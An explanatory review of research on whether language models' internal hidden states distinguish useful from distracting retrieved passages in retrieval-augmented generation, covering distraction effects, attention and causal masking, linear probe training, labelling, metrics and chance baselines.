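# Whether language models tell useful from distracting context before they answer, and what linear probes show

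## What the question means and how a language model reads its context

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many systems built on language models use a search engine to fetch passages from the web or a document collection, then add them to the user's question in the prompt, which is the text the model continues. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Search is imperfect, so often only a few of the fetched passages help. Several research groups have asked whether the numbers a network computes while processing the prompt separate the helpful passages from the rest before the model produces the first word of its answer. Their main tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label (here, helpful or not) from those numbers.

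An example from Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, makes the task concrete. The question is who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. Suppose the prompt contains that question and three passages:

- A passage on guitar showmanship, which recounts that Jimi Hendrix sometimes burned his guitar, most notably at Monterey, apparently to upstage The Who.
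- Notes to an episode of a music programme, which promise a showdown at Monterey Pop in 1967 and urge the audience to turn it up and burn it up, but never mention Hendrix.
- A piece of film trivia about Warren Beatty and the casting of *Splendour in the Grass*.

The passage about Hendrix is a useful passage, which contains the answer or directly supports it. The programme notes are a distracting passage, which resembles the question in topic or wording but does not help answer it. The film trivia is a random passage, which is unrelated to the question.

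The line between useful and distracting passages is less clear than in the example. Yeh and Li also count a passage as useful (their word is "relevant") when it supplies only one necessary step towards the answer. Some distracting passages are only on-topic, while others are false, and their effects can differ. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score for "Berlin" (the logit, which the model converts into a probability). A preceding claim that the capital is Munich lowered that score by 2.6. A preceding statement that the capital of France is Paris raised it by 1.8, despite not mentioning Germany, presumably because it shows what kind of answer should complete the sentence. So "distracting" describes a passage's content, and whether the passage does harm has to be tested separately.

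### What distracting passages do to answers

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, such as one about how far a neighbour rides to the bus station, to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved only 6% of the problems under every variation of the added sentence. The 95.0% baseline is inflated because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Comparing the altered problems with each other avoids that baseline. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic.

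Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, brought the question to RAG and proposed a measure. They showed a model a question $q$ with one unhelpful passage $p$, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

They called passages above 0.8 hard and passages below 0.2 weak, then put one of them in the prompt beside the useful passage. Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the useful passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distracting passage added and 75.2% with a hard one. Across seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, the hard passage lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points. Some loss is unsurprising, because the hard passages were chosen because they had already drawn out an answer when shown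 alone, but here the prompt also contained the right answer. In one case the useful passage named the film *Honeysuckle Rose*, but a small model, Falcon-3-3B, gave a film title that the distracting passage had explicitly labelled a misconception.

Better search does not remove the problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that unhelpful passages that a search system ranked higher were more distracting, and that adding a second ranking stage made the unhelpful passages near the top even more distracting.

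Newer models lose less accuracy when documents are added to the context, at least when those documents are realistic. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long documents and surrounded each source document with others of 10 to 40 pages. They reused the distracting documents from other questions as random documents, so the two sets matched in length and origin. Gpt-5-mini scored 76.3% with the source alone, 74.8% with four random documents added, and 70.7% with four distracting ones. Grok-4.3 scored 74.4%, 70.7% and 68.2% in the same three conditions. Gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with four distracting documents than with four random ones, though the gap is about four questions out of 270.

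Other 2026 measurements disagree about the size of the effect, and much of the disagreement comes from the test material. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro's average over eleven tests fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with distracting ones. A language model wrote the distracting documents specifically for each question, and the average is a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. Purely random text can look harmless on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), putting 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions changed gpt-5.5's accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, in both directions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 12.2 points for gpt-5.5 and 53.2 points for Mistral-Large-3.

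Distracting passages lower accuracy in the open models that probing studies use, even when a useful passage is present. Yeh and Li tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on four question sets, each split into questions the model could or could not answer without any passage, which gives 24 comparisons. Adding three distracting passages to the useful one lowered accuracy in all 24, by 0.9 to 23.9 points. Adding three random passages lowered it in 16 and raised it in 8. Yeh and Li describe accuracy as largely preserved once a useful passage is present. That is fair compared with prompts that have no useful passage, but their table also shows a consistent loss from distracting passages. Some of the groups are small (about 50 questions), so the consistency is better evidence than any single figure.

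A small share of distracting text can also cause much of the performance loss. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) held the prompt at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of unhelpful text that was distracting. For Qwen2.5-7B on one question set, 58% of the total loss occurred by the time that share reached 10%.

Training can reduce the harm from irrelevant context. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model of that name, documents without the answer lowered the model's factual scores by 30–40% compared with no documents, and training on question-answering examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

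### From the prompt to the first word

These figures don't show where the error arises. A model might fail to distinguish the Hendrix passage from the programme notes, or it might distinguish them and still answer incorrectly. Finding out which happens means looking inside the network, and describing that requires a few terms.

The network first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates these lists in turn. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, so a 32-layer model produces 32 hidden states for the token "Monterey".

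Inside a layer, information moves between tokens only through attention heads. (The rest of the layer transforms each token's list separately.) A head computes, from the hidden states, a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for every token $i$. It then decides how much token $i$ draws on token $j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{z_{i\ell}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

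Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $o_i$ is what the head contributes to token $i$. The weights for any one token sum to 1, so the more weight a head puts on the programme notes, the less it can put on the Hendrix passage.

In the prompt pass, the model runs the whole prompt through all its layers before it generates anything. The last prompt token's hidden state after the final layer determines the probability of every possible first output token. Most probes read that same token's hidden state, though the layer varies. "Before it answers" means during the prompt pass, before the model has produced any output, including written reasoning.

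### Why the order of question and passage matters

The sums above run only over $\ell \le i$ and $j \le i$, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This restriction, called causal masking, lets a model learn to predict the next token without access to it.

When the three passages come before the question, the hidden states for the tokens of the Hendrix passage cannot depend on the question at any layer. They are the same whether the question is about burning guitars or Warren Beatty. They can encode that the passage is about rock guitarists and names a person, but not that it is useful, because usefulness depends on the question. Only the hidden states for the question's tokens and those after them can combine information from the passage and the question, and the last prompt token can draw on all of both.

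When the question comes first, every passage token can attend to it, so the hidden states of the Hendrix passage can encode whether the passage is relevant. Its tokens can also attend to any earlier passage, so a passage's hidden states depend on where it appears in the prompt.

A probe that reads passage tokens in a passages-first prompt can therefore at best use general features, such as whether a passage is the sort of text that tends to contain answers. In *END*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the last token of prompts with one passage followed by the question. They kept the 30% of passages with the highest scores and counted how many of the useful ones were among them. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 97% were. When they deleted the question, the figure was 36%, little better than the 30% that random selection would give. When they moved the question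 in front of the passage, it was 83%. The probe had never trained on question-first prompts, so this last drop does not mean that they carry less information.

### What "early" means

Studies of this kind often report that the distinction appears in "early layers", and the word can mean two things. Layer 13 lies 41% of the way through a 32-layer network and 16% of the way through an 80-layer one. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, makes models of different size comparable, but it is not obviously the right scale. Jin and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving at around layers 10 to 15 in both the 32-layer and the 80-layer version of Llama 3, which is the same place when counted in layers and a very different one when counted as a fraction. The choice has a practical side, because a system that stops at layer 13 to discard passages has spent 41%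 of a full pass over them in the smaller model and only 16% in the larger. (Some papers number the first layer 0, which shifts relative depth by about three percentage points in a 32-layer network.)

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The sentence "the model can tell which passages are useful" can mean four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The information is decodable. A probe can recover from the hidden state whether the passage is useful. The hidden state might record only that question and passage both mention Monterey, with the probe turning that overlap into a verdict.
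- The model computes it. The network's own processing produces the distinction. Support for this claim has to rule out the possibility that the probe assembles the answer from simpler ingredients, such as shared words.
- The model uses it. The answer depends on the distinction. To show this, researchers have to alter the internal signal and see whether the output changes.
- The model says it. The output reflects the distinction, for instance when the model replies that a passage does not contain the answer. The NO-RESPONSE test of Amiraz and colleagues measures this.

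One of these claims can hold without the others. Yeh and Li gave Gemma3-27B a random passage along with trivia questions that it answers correctly without one. The version trained to follow instructions declined to answer 97.6% of the questions, while the base version, which lacks that training, declined 3.8%. Instruction training changed what the model says about an unhelpful passage, but the refusal rates alone don't show whether it also changed what the model computes. A model that sorts its context correctly can still be distracted. Kukreja and colleagues found that the attention heads that fetch answers from context largely ignored an unrelated sentence, but the score of the right answer still fell.

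A probe directly tests only whether information can be decoded from the hidden state. If a probe can identify the Hendrix passage but the programme notes still make the model less accurate, then either the model does not fully use the information the probe decodes, or the probe computes a distinction that the model does not.

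## How a linear probe for useful context is trained and scored

Training a probe leaves the language model itself unchanged. Researchers run the model on examples whose labels they know, save some of its hidden states, and fit a small classifier to them. For useful context, the procedure of Jin and colleagues comes to six steps:

1. Collect questions, each with a useful passage and one or more distracting ones.
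2. Label the useful passages 1 and the distracting passages 0.
3. Put each passage in a prompt of its own, together with its question. Run the model over the prompt and save the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer.
4. Set some questions aside for testing, along with all their passages.
5. For each layer, fit a classifier that predicts the label from that layer's hidden state.
6. Score every classifier on the questions set aside.

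A 32-layer model therefore yields 32 probes, and a plot of their scores by layer shows where the label becomes easy to decode. Jin and colleagues trained their probes on 1,000 questions from each question set and tested them on about 2,600 from each of the two real sets.

The prompt in step 3 can vary. Jin and colleagues asked the model to answer the question. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, followed much the same steps but asked the model to rate how relevant the passage was. Asking for an answer is closer to ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, where nobody tells the model to grade its sources. The difference may not matter much, because when Jin and colleagues tried a prompt that asked the model to judge the passage, their probe did only slightly better.

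### The classifier

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant called the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the bias and $p$ the probability that the passage is useful. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take $w = (0.8, -0.5)$, $h = (1.2, 0.4)$ and $b = -0.3$:

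$$0.8 \times 1.2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.46, \qquad \sigma(0.46) \approx 0.61$$

The probe gives this passage a 61% chance of being useful. A sum of zero would give 50%, so the hidden states where the sum is zero form the boundary between useful and distracting. With two numbers in the hidden state, the boundary is a straight line, and with thousands of numbers it is the flat equivalent. A linear probe succeeds only if such a boundary mostly separates the useful passages from the distracting ones.

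Training searches for the weights and bias that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, write out the standard version (their probes concern step-by-step reasoning, but the mathematics is the same):

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

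The first part is an average over the $N$ training passages, where $y_i$ is the label of passage $i$. It increases as the probe gives the true label a lower probability. The toy passage adds $-\log 0.61 \approx 0.49$ to the sum if it is useful and $-\log 0.39 \approx 0.94$ if it is distracting. The second part, the regularisation penalty, increases with the size of the weights, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

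The penalty matters because hidden states are so long. When a hidden state has more numbers than there are training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. One probe in *Before the Choice* (2026), for example, had 2,625 training examples and hidden states of 5,376 numbers. Some researchers also shorten the hidden state before training the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reduces 2,048 numbers to the 16 combinations that vary most across the training examples.

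Before fitting the probe, Mehrafarin and Konstas also rescale every number in the hidden state to have the same average and spread, because otherwise the penalty would fall unevenly on numbers that tend to be large or small. They compute the average and spread from the training examples alone, so the test examples don't influence the probe.

### Where the labels come from

A probe can be no better than its definition of "useful", and in practice the labels supply that definition.

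The simplest rule labels a passage useful if it contains the text of the answer. *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this rule can accept passages that don't support the answer and reject passages that do. Suppose the question is who burned his guitar at Monterey. The rule accepts a list of everyone who played there because it contains the words "Jimi Hendrix", even though the list doesn't mention a burned guitar. It rejects a passage saying that the leader of the Experience burned his guitar there, because the passage doesn't give Hendrix's name.

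Human judges avoid these errors, at a cost, but someone still has to decide where usefulness starts. Bernardelle and colleagues used 11,386 pairs of web-search question and passage that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3. Counting grades 1 to 3 as relevant makes 32% of the pairs positive. Counting only grades 2 and 3 makes it 15%. The gap consists of grade-1 passages, which are related to the question but don't suffice to answer it. Many of those are what other studies call distracting passages, so under the looser cut a probe earns credit for putting them on the useful side. The stricter cut is the better match for the question of whether a model can tell useful from distracting context. (Bernardelle and colleagues report both.)

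The third option is to have another language model assign the labels. Yeh and Li gave GPT-5 the question, the correct answers and the passage. When they checked a random sample of 50 labels by hand, they agreed with every "relevant" label and found that fewer than 5% of the passages labelled "distracting" gave indirect support for the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate against 115 human-labelled examples, though Gemini judged the whole context rather than single passages.

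Other comparisons are less reassuring. In *ARHN* (2026), two people re-examined 500 supposedly unhelpful passages to find those that did contain an answer, and the best of three Qwen3 models agreed with them only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, on a scale explained below). The sample was deliberately rich in doubtful cases, so this result reflects borderline passages more than typical ones. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that models tend to call a passage relevant because it contains words from the question. A probe trained on such labels could therefore score well by detecting shared words.

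Researchers can also avoid this problem by writing the passages themselves. Jin and colleagues did this for one of their three question sets, putting a made-up password in the useful passage and near-identical sentences about other passwords in the distracting ones.

The choice of passages to label 0 matters as much as the labelling rule. If they are random, like the film trivia in the Monterey example, the probe only has to detect a change of subject, so it could score high without being able to tell the Hendrix passage from the programme notes.

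### Which token to read

Most studies read the hidden state at the last prompt token, which can draw on the whole prompt and which the model uses to predict the first word of the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* adds that, at this point, the model has not yet generated any text that could influence the hidden state.

But the last token is often formatting. Chat models wrap the user's message in a fixed template, and some templates end with a line break that is the same in every prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared two places to read a probe for short-term versus long-term choices. The best layer gave about 93% accuracy at the closing line break and 99.2% at the last word of the user's text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probed six models for whether a prompt looks like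 a test. In one of them, scores at the last token were near chance in all but the first few layers, so the study also averaged the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens.

Averaging over all tokens is the usual alternative to probing the last token, and it seems to add little where the last token works. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found small gains from averaging when detecting sentiment in three models, none of them statistically significant. Averaging may also suit useful context poorly, because when the passage comes first, a plain average gives most of the weight to passage tokens, which the question cannot have influenced. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, train a component that decides how to combine all tokens and all layers. This suits a product that needs a good classifier, but it is less helpful for finding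 where in the network a distinction appears. The larger versions, with up to 35 million trainable parameters, could also learn much of the distinction themselves instead of reading it from the model.

### How many examples a probe needs

The number of training examples a probe needs depends on what it has to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three labels on 10 to 590 examples and recorded where the score levelled off, meaning that doubling the data again would raise it by no more than 0.01. On Gemma-3-27B, probes for whether a situation is high-stakes levelled off at 110 to 170 examples. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 350 or more, and some were still improving at 590.

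The reason was the variety of the examples. For every label, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 examples of a given kind to get halfway to its best score on that kind. But training on one kind of high-stakes situation carried over almost completely to the others, while training on one way of disobeying an instruction helped much less with other ways. Usefulness was not among the three labels. It resembles instruction-following in that both concern how two pieces of text relate, so a probe for useful passages may well need many kinds of question and distractor more than it needs many examples of any one kind.

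*RAPTOR* (2026) found that probe accuracy largely follows the ratio of training examples to numbers in the hidden state. In *Before the Choice*, one probe's score rose from 0.39 with about 218 training examples to 0.75 with 852. A low score from a small training set is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information.

Search results contain many more unhelpful passages than useful ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas balance the two classes by discarding examples of the more common one. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) instead kept all the examples and gave the rare class more weight in the loss. With 1 to 10 positive examples, this raised the area under the ROC curve (defined below) by about 0.05 on both of their tasks, spam and dishonesty. With 50 or more, the gain nearly vanished. So with a thousand useful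 passages, either approach should work.

### Keeping questions apart, and choosing the layer

All the passages for one question have to go into the same set, training or test. Prompts that share a question have similar hidden states, so if they are split between the sets, the probe can use what it learned about that question in training.

The resulting error can go in either direction. If most of the passages found for a question are useful, a probe that only identifies the question can label the remaining ones "useful" and look better than it is. The probe looks worse than it is when each question has one useful and one distracting passage, because the test passage's near-twin in the training set always has the opposite label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports the second case for a probe that detects passages contradicting what a model has memorised. Splitting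 the pairs between training and test sets gave an accuracy of 0.24 at one layer, far below chance, and keeping them together gave 0.56.

A careless split between training and test data can distort a probe's score a lot or hardly at all. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a question set with several questions about each person. One probe, a small neural network reading Mistral's hidden states, scored 0.681 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split and 0.867 when they were not. The score of a different detection method in the same paper changed by less than 0.03. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probed for errors in worked solutions, the two ways of splitting gave scores within 0.003 of each other. Nobody can tell in advance how large the distortion will be, and splitting by question takes little extra work.

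The 11,386 pairs used by Bernardelle and colleagues come from only 54 questions, so there are fewer independent test cases than the number of passages suggests. They divided the questions into five groups and tested on each in turn, training on the other four. Each test therefore covers 10 or 11 questions, and the scores differ noticeably from one group to the next.

The layer must also be chosen without using the test set. Bernardelle and colleagues tried 13 penalty strengths at every layer, which for a 32-layer model makes 416 candidate probes. The best of 416 probes on any set of questions does well partly by luck, so they picked the layer and penalty on a separate validation set, then scored the chosen probe once on the test set. They also report the score of the layer that did best on the test set, which they call the oracle. The oracle score is an upper bound, not a fair estimate of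 performance, though the two scores never differed by more than 0.04 in their data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) searched over token positions as well as layers, which adds candidates and makes the validation set more important.

Jin and colleagues chose layer 13 after looking at recall by layer on the same question sets they then used to report results. Recall is nearly flat around that layer, so the choice probably inflated their results very little.

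### Scores and their chance levels

A probe's score means little without the score an uninformed probe would get, which depends on the metric and on the share of passages that are useful. The table gives this baseline for two mixtures of useful and distracting passages.

| Metric | What it measures | Uninformed score, half the passages useful | Uninformed score, 1 in 13 useful |
|---|---|---|---|
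| Accuracy | Share of passages labelled correctly | 0.50 | 0.92 (always "distracting") |
| Top-30% recall | Share of useful passages among the 30% with the highest scores | 0.30 | 0.31 (four kept) |
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall | 0.67 (always "useful") | 0.14 (always "useful") |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a useful passage outscores an unhelpful one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the labels beyond chance | 0 | 0 |
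| Usable information | Bits the probe gains about the label | 0 (of at most 1) | 0 (of at most 0.39) |

F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of passages called useful that really are, and recall is the share of useful passages that the probe catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On balanced data, a probe that labels every context useful has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.67. An F1 of 0.70 is barely better than that. Jin and colleagues got scores of 0.60 to 0.71 from probes on networks with random weights.

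The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, depends only on how the probe ranks the passages, so it needs no cut-off and its chance level is 0.5 whatever the share of positive examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore chose it for data in which only 17% to 28% of the examples were positive. But 0.5 is an average, and on a small test set even a high AUC can occur by chance. In a comparison of 108 examples with 62, Yen found that probes with random weights scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91.

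Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement with the labels, $p_o$, and subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if the probe handed out the same number of each verdict at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Bernardelle and colleagues use kappa because it lets them compare a probe with the model's own written ratings, which are verdicts without scores. Kappa's chance term becomes unstable when one class dominates, according to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), so kappas from datasets with very different class balances are hard to compare.

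Usable information solves a different problem. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, found that once accuracy is high at most layers, it no longer shows which layer separates the classes best. They measured how much a linear probe's uncertainty about the label $Y$ falls when it gets to read the hidden state $R$:

$$I(R \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

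$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the hidden state, which is 1 bit for balanced labels. $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the true label. Probes at two layers can both have 100% accuracy but differ in usable information. If the probe at one layer always assigns the true label 0.61, as in the toy case, and the probe at the other always assigns it 0.99, usable information is about 0.29 bits at the first layer and 0.99 bits at the second.

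### Thirteen passages, one of them useful

Each of Jin and colleagues' synthetic questions comes with one useful passage and 12 distracting ones. For top-30% recall, the system keeps three or four of the 13 passages, since 30% of 13 is 3.9. If the useful passage is among them, recall is 1, but precision is at most a third because the other two or three are distractors. Even a perfect probe does no better, because it must still keep three or four passages.

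Suppose the system keeps four of 13 passages and the only useful one ranks fourth. Recall is 1, the same as if the useful passage had ranked first. AUC is 0.75 instead of 1, because the useful passage outscores only 9 of the 12 distractors. Top-1 recall, which counts only the highest-scoring passage and has a chance level of 0.08, is 0 instead of 1. The verdicts match the labels on 10 of the 13 passages, or 0.77, but chance agreement is 0.66, so kappa is only 0.32.

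A filter whose worst mistake is to throw away the answer should aim for high recall, but this can let some distractors through. The distractors that remain are the ones the probe scored highest, and they may be the most harmful, as Amiraz and colleagues found for search rankings.

Tyagi and Heimersheim use a stricter measure, recall at a cut-off that admits only 1% of negative examples. With 12 distractors per question, that cut-off would admit about one distractor for every eight questions, while the top-30% rule admits at least two for every question.

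## Probing passages one at a time

Jin and colleagues built on earlier work about questions that the accompanying text does not answer. Language models often make up answers to such questions. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the models' hidden states still differ between questions that the text answers and questions that it doesn't. If the text is a single passage, this is almost the same task as telling a useful passage from a distracting one.

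### Questions the text does not answer

Slobodkin and colleagues studied three instruction-trained models, Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), on three question sets. SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a single paragraph, and about half of the test questions have no answer in their paragraph. For Natural Questions, the researchers made the unanswerable examples themselves. They removed the paragraph that annotators had marked as containing the answer and gave the model the remaining paragraph from the same article that was closest in meaning to the question. They used a similar method for MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, replacing the paragraph needed for at least one step.

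For each model and question set, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the step where the model generates its first token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. With "unanswerable" as the positive class, the probes reached F1 scores of 75.5 to 90.4 out of 100. Probes on the first layer, where the network has not yet moved any information between tokens, scored 15.1 to 48.4.

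The first layer is too weak a baseline, because a token's hidden state there depends only on the token itself and gives a probe almost no useful information. A better baseline is to call every question unanswerable. Given the sizes of the test sets, that rule would score 67 on SQuAD, 57 on MuSiQue and 82 on Natural Questions, where 69% of the test questions are unanswerable. The probes beat it by 16 to 24 points on SQuAD and 18 to 21 on MuSiQue, but by only 4 to 6 on Natural Questions.

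Wrong labels may have lowered the probes' scores on Natural Questions. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used the same version of the question set and checked 100 of their detector's errors by hand. Of the 25 errors on Natural Questions examples labelled unanswerable, 11 came from labels that looked incorrect.

Slobodkin and colleagues also compared two prompts, one that only asked for an answer and one that mentioned that the question might be unanswerable. For Flan-T5-xxl on Natural Questions, this hint raised the F1 of the model's replies (whether it declined when it should) from 5.7 to 85.6, while the probe's score went from 86.1 to 86.2. Across the nine combinations of model and question set, the hint improved the probe by more than about a point only once. The distinction between answerable and unanswerable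 questions was therefore about as decodable when the model's replies didn't reflect it as when they did. With the hint, the replies of all three models scored higher than the probe on SQuAD but still lower on MuSiQue.

Flan-UL2 seems to use the signal. The researchers computed a projection that prevents any linear classifier from recovering answerability from the hidden states, while changing those states as little as possible. Applying it as the model began its reply lowered the replies' F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 31.2. Some of that drop may be due to general damage, because the share of answerable questions that the model got exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

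In three-dimensional plots of the hidden states, the unanswerable questions that a model wrongly answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it declined. The internal signal may therefore be weaker when the model goes wrong.

### A password among near-identical passwords

Jin and colleagues extended this approach by probing every layer instead of only the last, and by using the probe to sort many passages instead of judging one text. They trained the probe on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and gave each model one passage at a time along with the question.

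Two of the question sets are real: Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. In the hard version of Natural Questions, the distracting passages have higher similarity scores with the question than in the easy version. The third set, NoisyRetrieval, uses the made-up passwords, which let Jin and colleagues control how closely the distracting passages resemble the useful one.

Each NoisyRetrieval question asks for the password to an object with five attributes: owner, colour, material, brand and type of item. For a question about Jack's green wooden Benz phone, the useful passage gives that phone's password in the middle of unrelated essay text. Each of the 12 distracting passages gives the password to a different object, and the difficulty level is the number of attributes that object shares with Jack's phone. A level 1 distractor might concern Paul's red golden Apple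 phone, and a level 4 distractor might concern Jack's green wooden Benz laptop. Level 0 passages contain no password sentence, so they are random rather than distracting.

The table shows how Llama-3-8B answered when given all 13 passages together, first at about 4,000 tokens and then after Jin and colleagues doubled the length with random text. The last column shows the probe's top-30% recall when the model processed each passage separately.

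| Attributes shared with the target | Accuracy, about 4,000 tokens | Accuracy, about 8,000 tokens | Probe's top-30% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

With four shared attributes, the model was right 8% of the time, no better than if it had picked one of the 13 passwords at random. The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, were right 52% and 25% of the time at this level in the same kind of test.

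The scores of 0.08 and 0.99 come from different tasks. The model had to choose among 13 passages in one prompt, while the probe scored hidden states from prompts that each contained one passage. A model might judge each passage correctly alone and still fail to pick out the useful one among similar passages. The measures also differ, since top-30% recall doesn't require the useful passage to rank first.

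### Results by layer

On the real question sets, recall was nearly as high. These are the scores at layer 13, again for the top 30%:

| Model | Natural Questions, easy | Natural Questions, hard | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Harder distractors lower the probe's performance by one to six points on Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues summarise the layer-by-layer curves as recall above 0.95 from around layer 13. They then used that layer to discard passages before the model answers, which improved many of its answers and reduced computation.

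They conclude that the ability depends on the number of layers processed, not on model size, because the probe levelled off between layers 10 and 15 in both the 32-layer and the 80-layer Llama 3. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. Top-30% recall also makes a plateau likely, because once it is close to 1 it has almost no room to rise, even if later layers separate the passages more cleanly. Yeh and Li found that retrieved passages have less influence in later layers, which give increasing weight to the model's internal knowledge.

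### Networks with random weights

A probe has thousands of weights, so it might learn the task itself and use the language model only as a source of miscellaneous features. To test this, Jin and colleagues reset all of each model's weights to random values, except those in the embedding layer, which turns each token into its initial list of numbers. They then trained new probes on these randomized models. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models.

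| Question set | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyRetrieval | 0.60–0.64 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.70–0.71 | 0.88–0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.66–0.67 | 0.86–0.90 |

A network with random weights is a stricter comparison than chance, because it still passes on some information about the words in its input. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe could partly predict whether a film review was positive from a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model.

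Whether 0.60 to 0.71 is above chance at all depends on the mix of passages. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out the expected F1 of a classifier that has no information. If $b$ is the share of passages that are useful and $s$ is the share that the classifier calls useful, their result comes to

$$E(F_1) = \frac{2bs}{b+s}$$

This score increases with $s$, so an uninformed classifier does best by calling everything useful, which gives $2b/(1+b)$. If it instead guesses "useful" exactly as often as useful passages occur, $s = b$ and the score is $b$. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values in text, uses this second score as its baseline. On an even mix of useful and distracting passages, the two baselines are 0.67 and 0.50.

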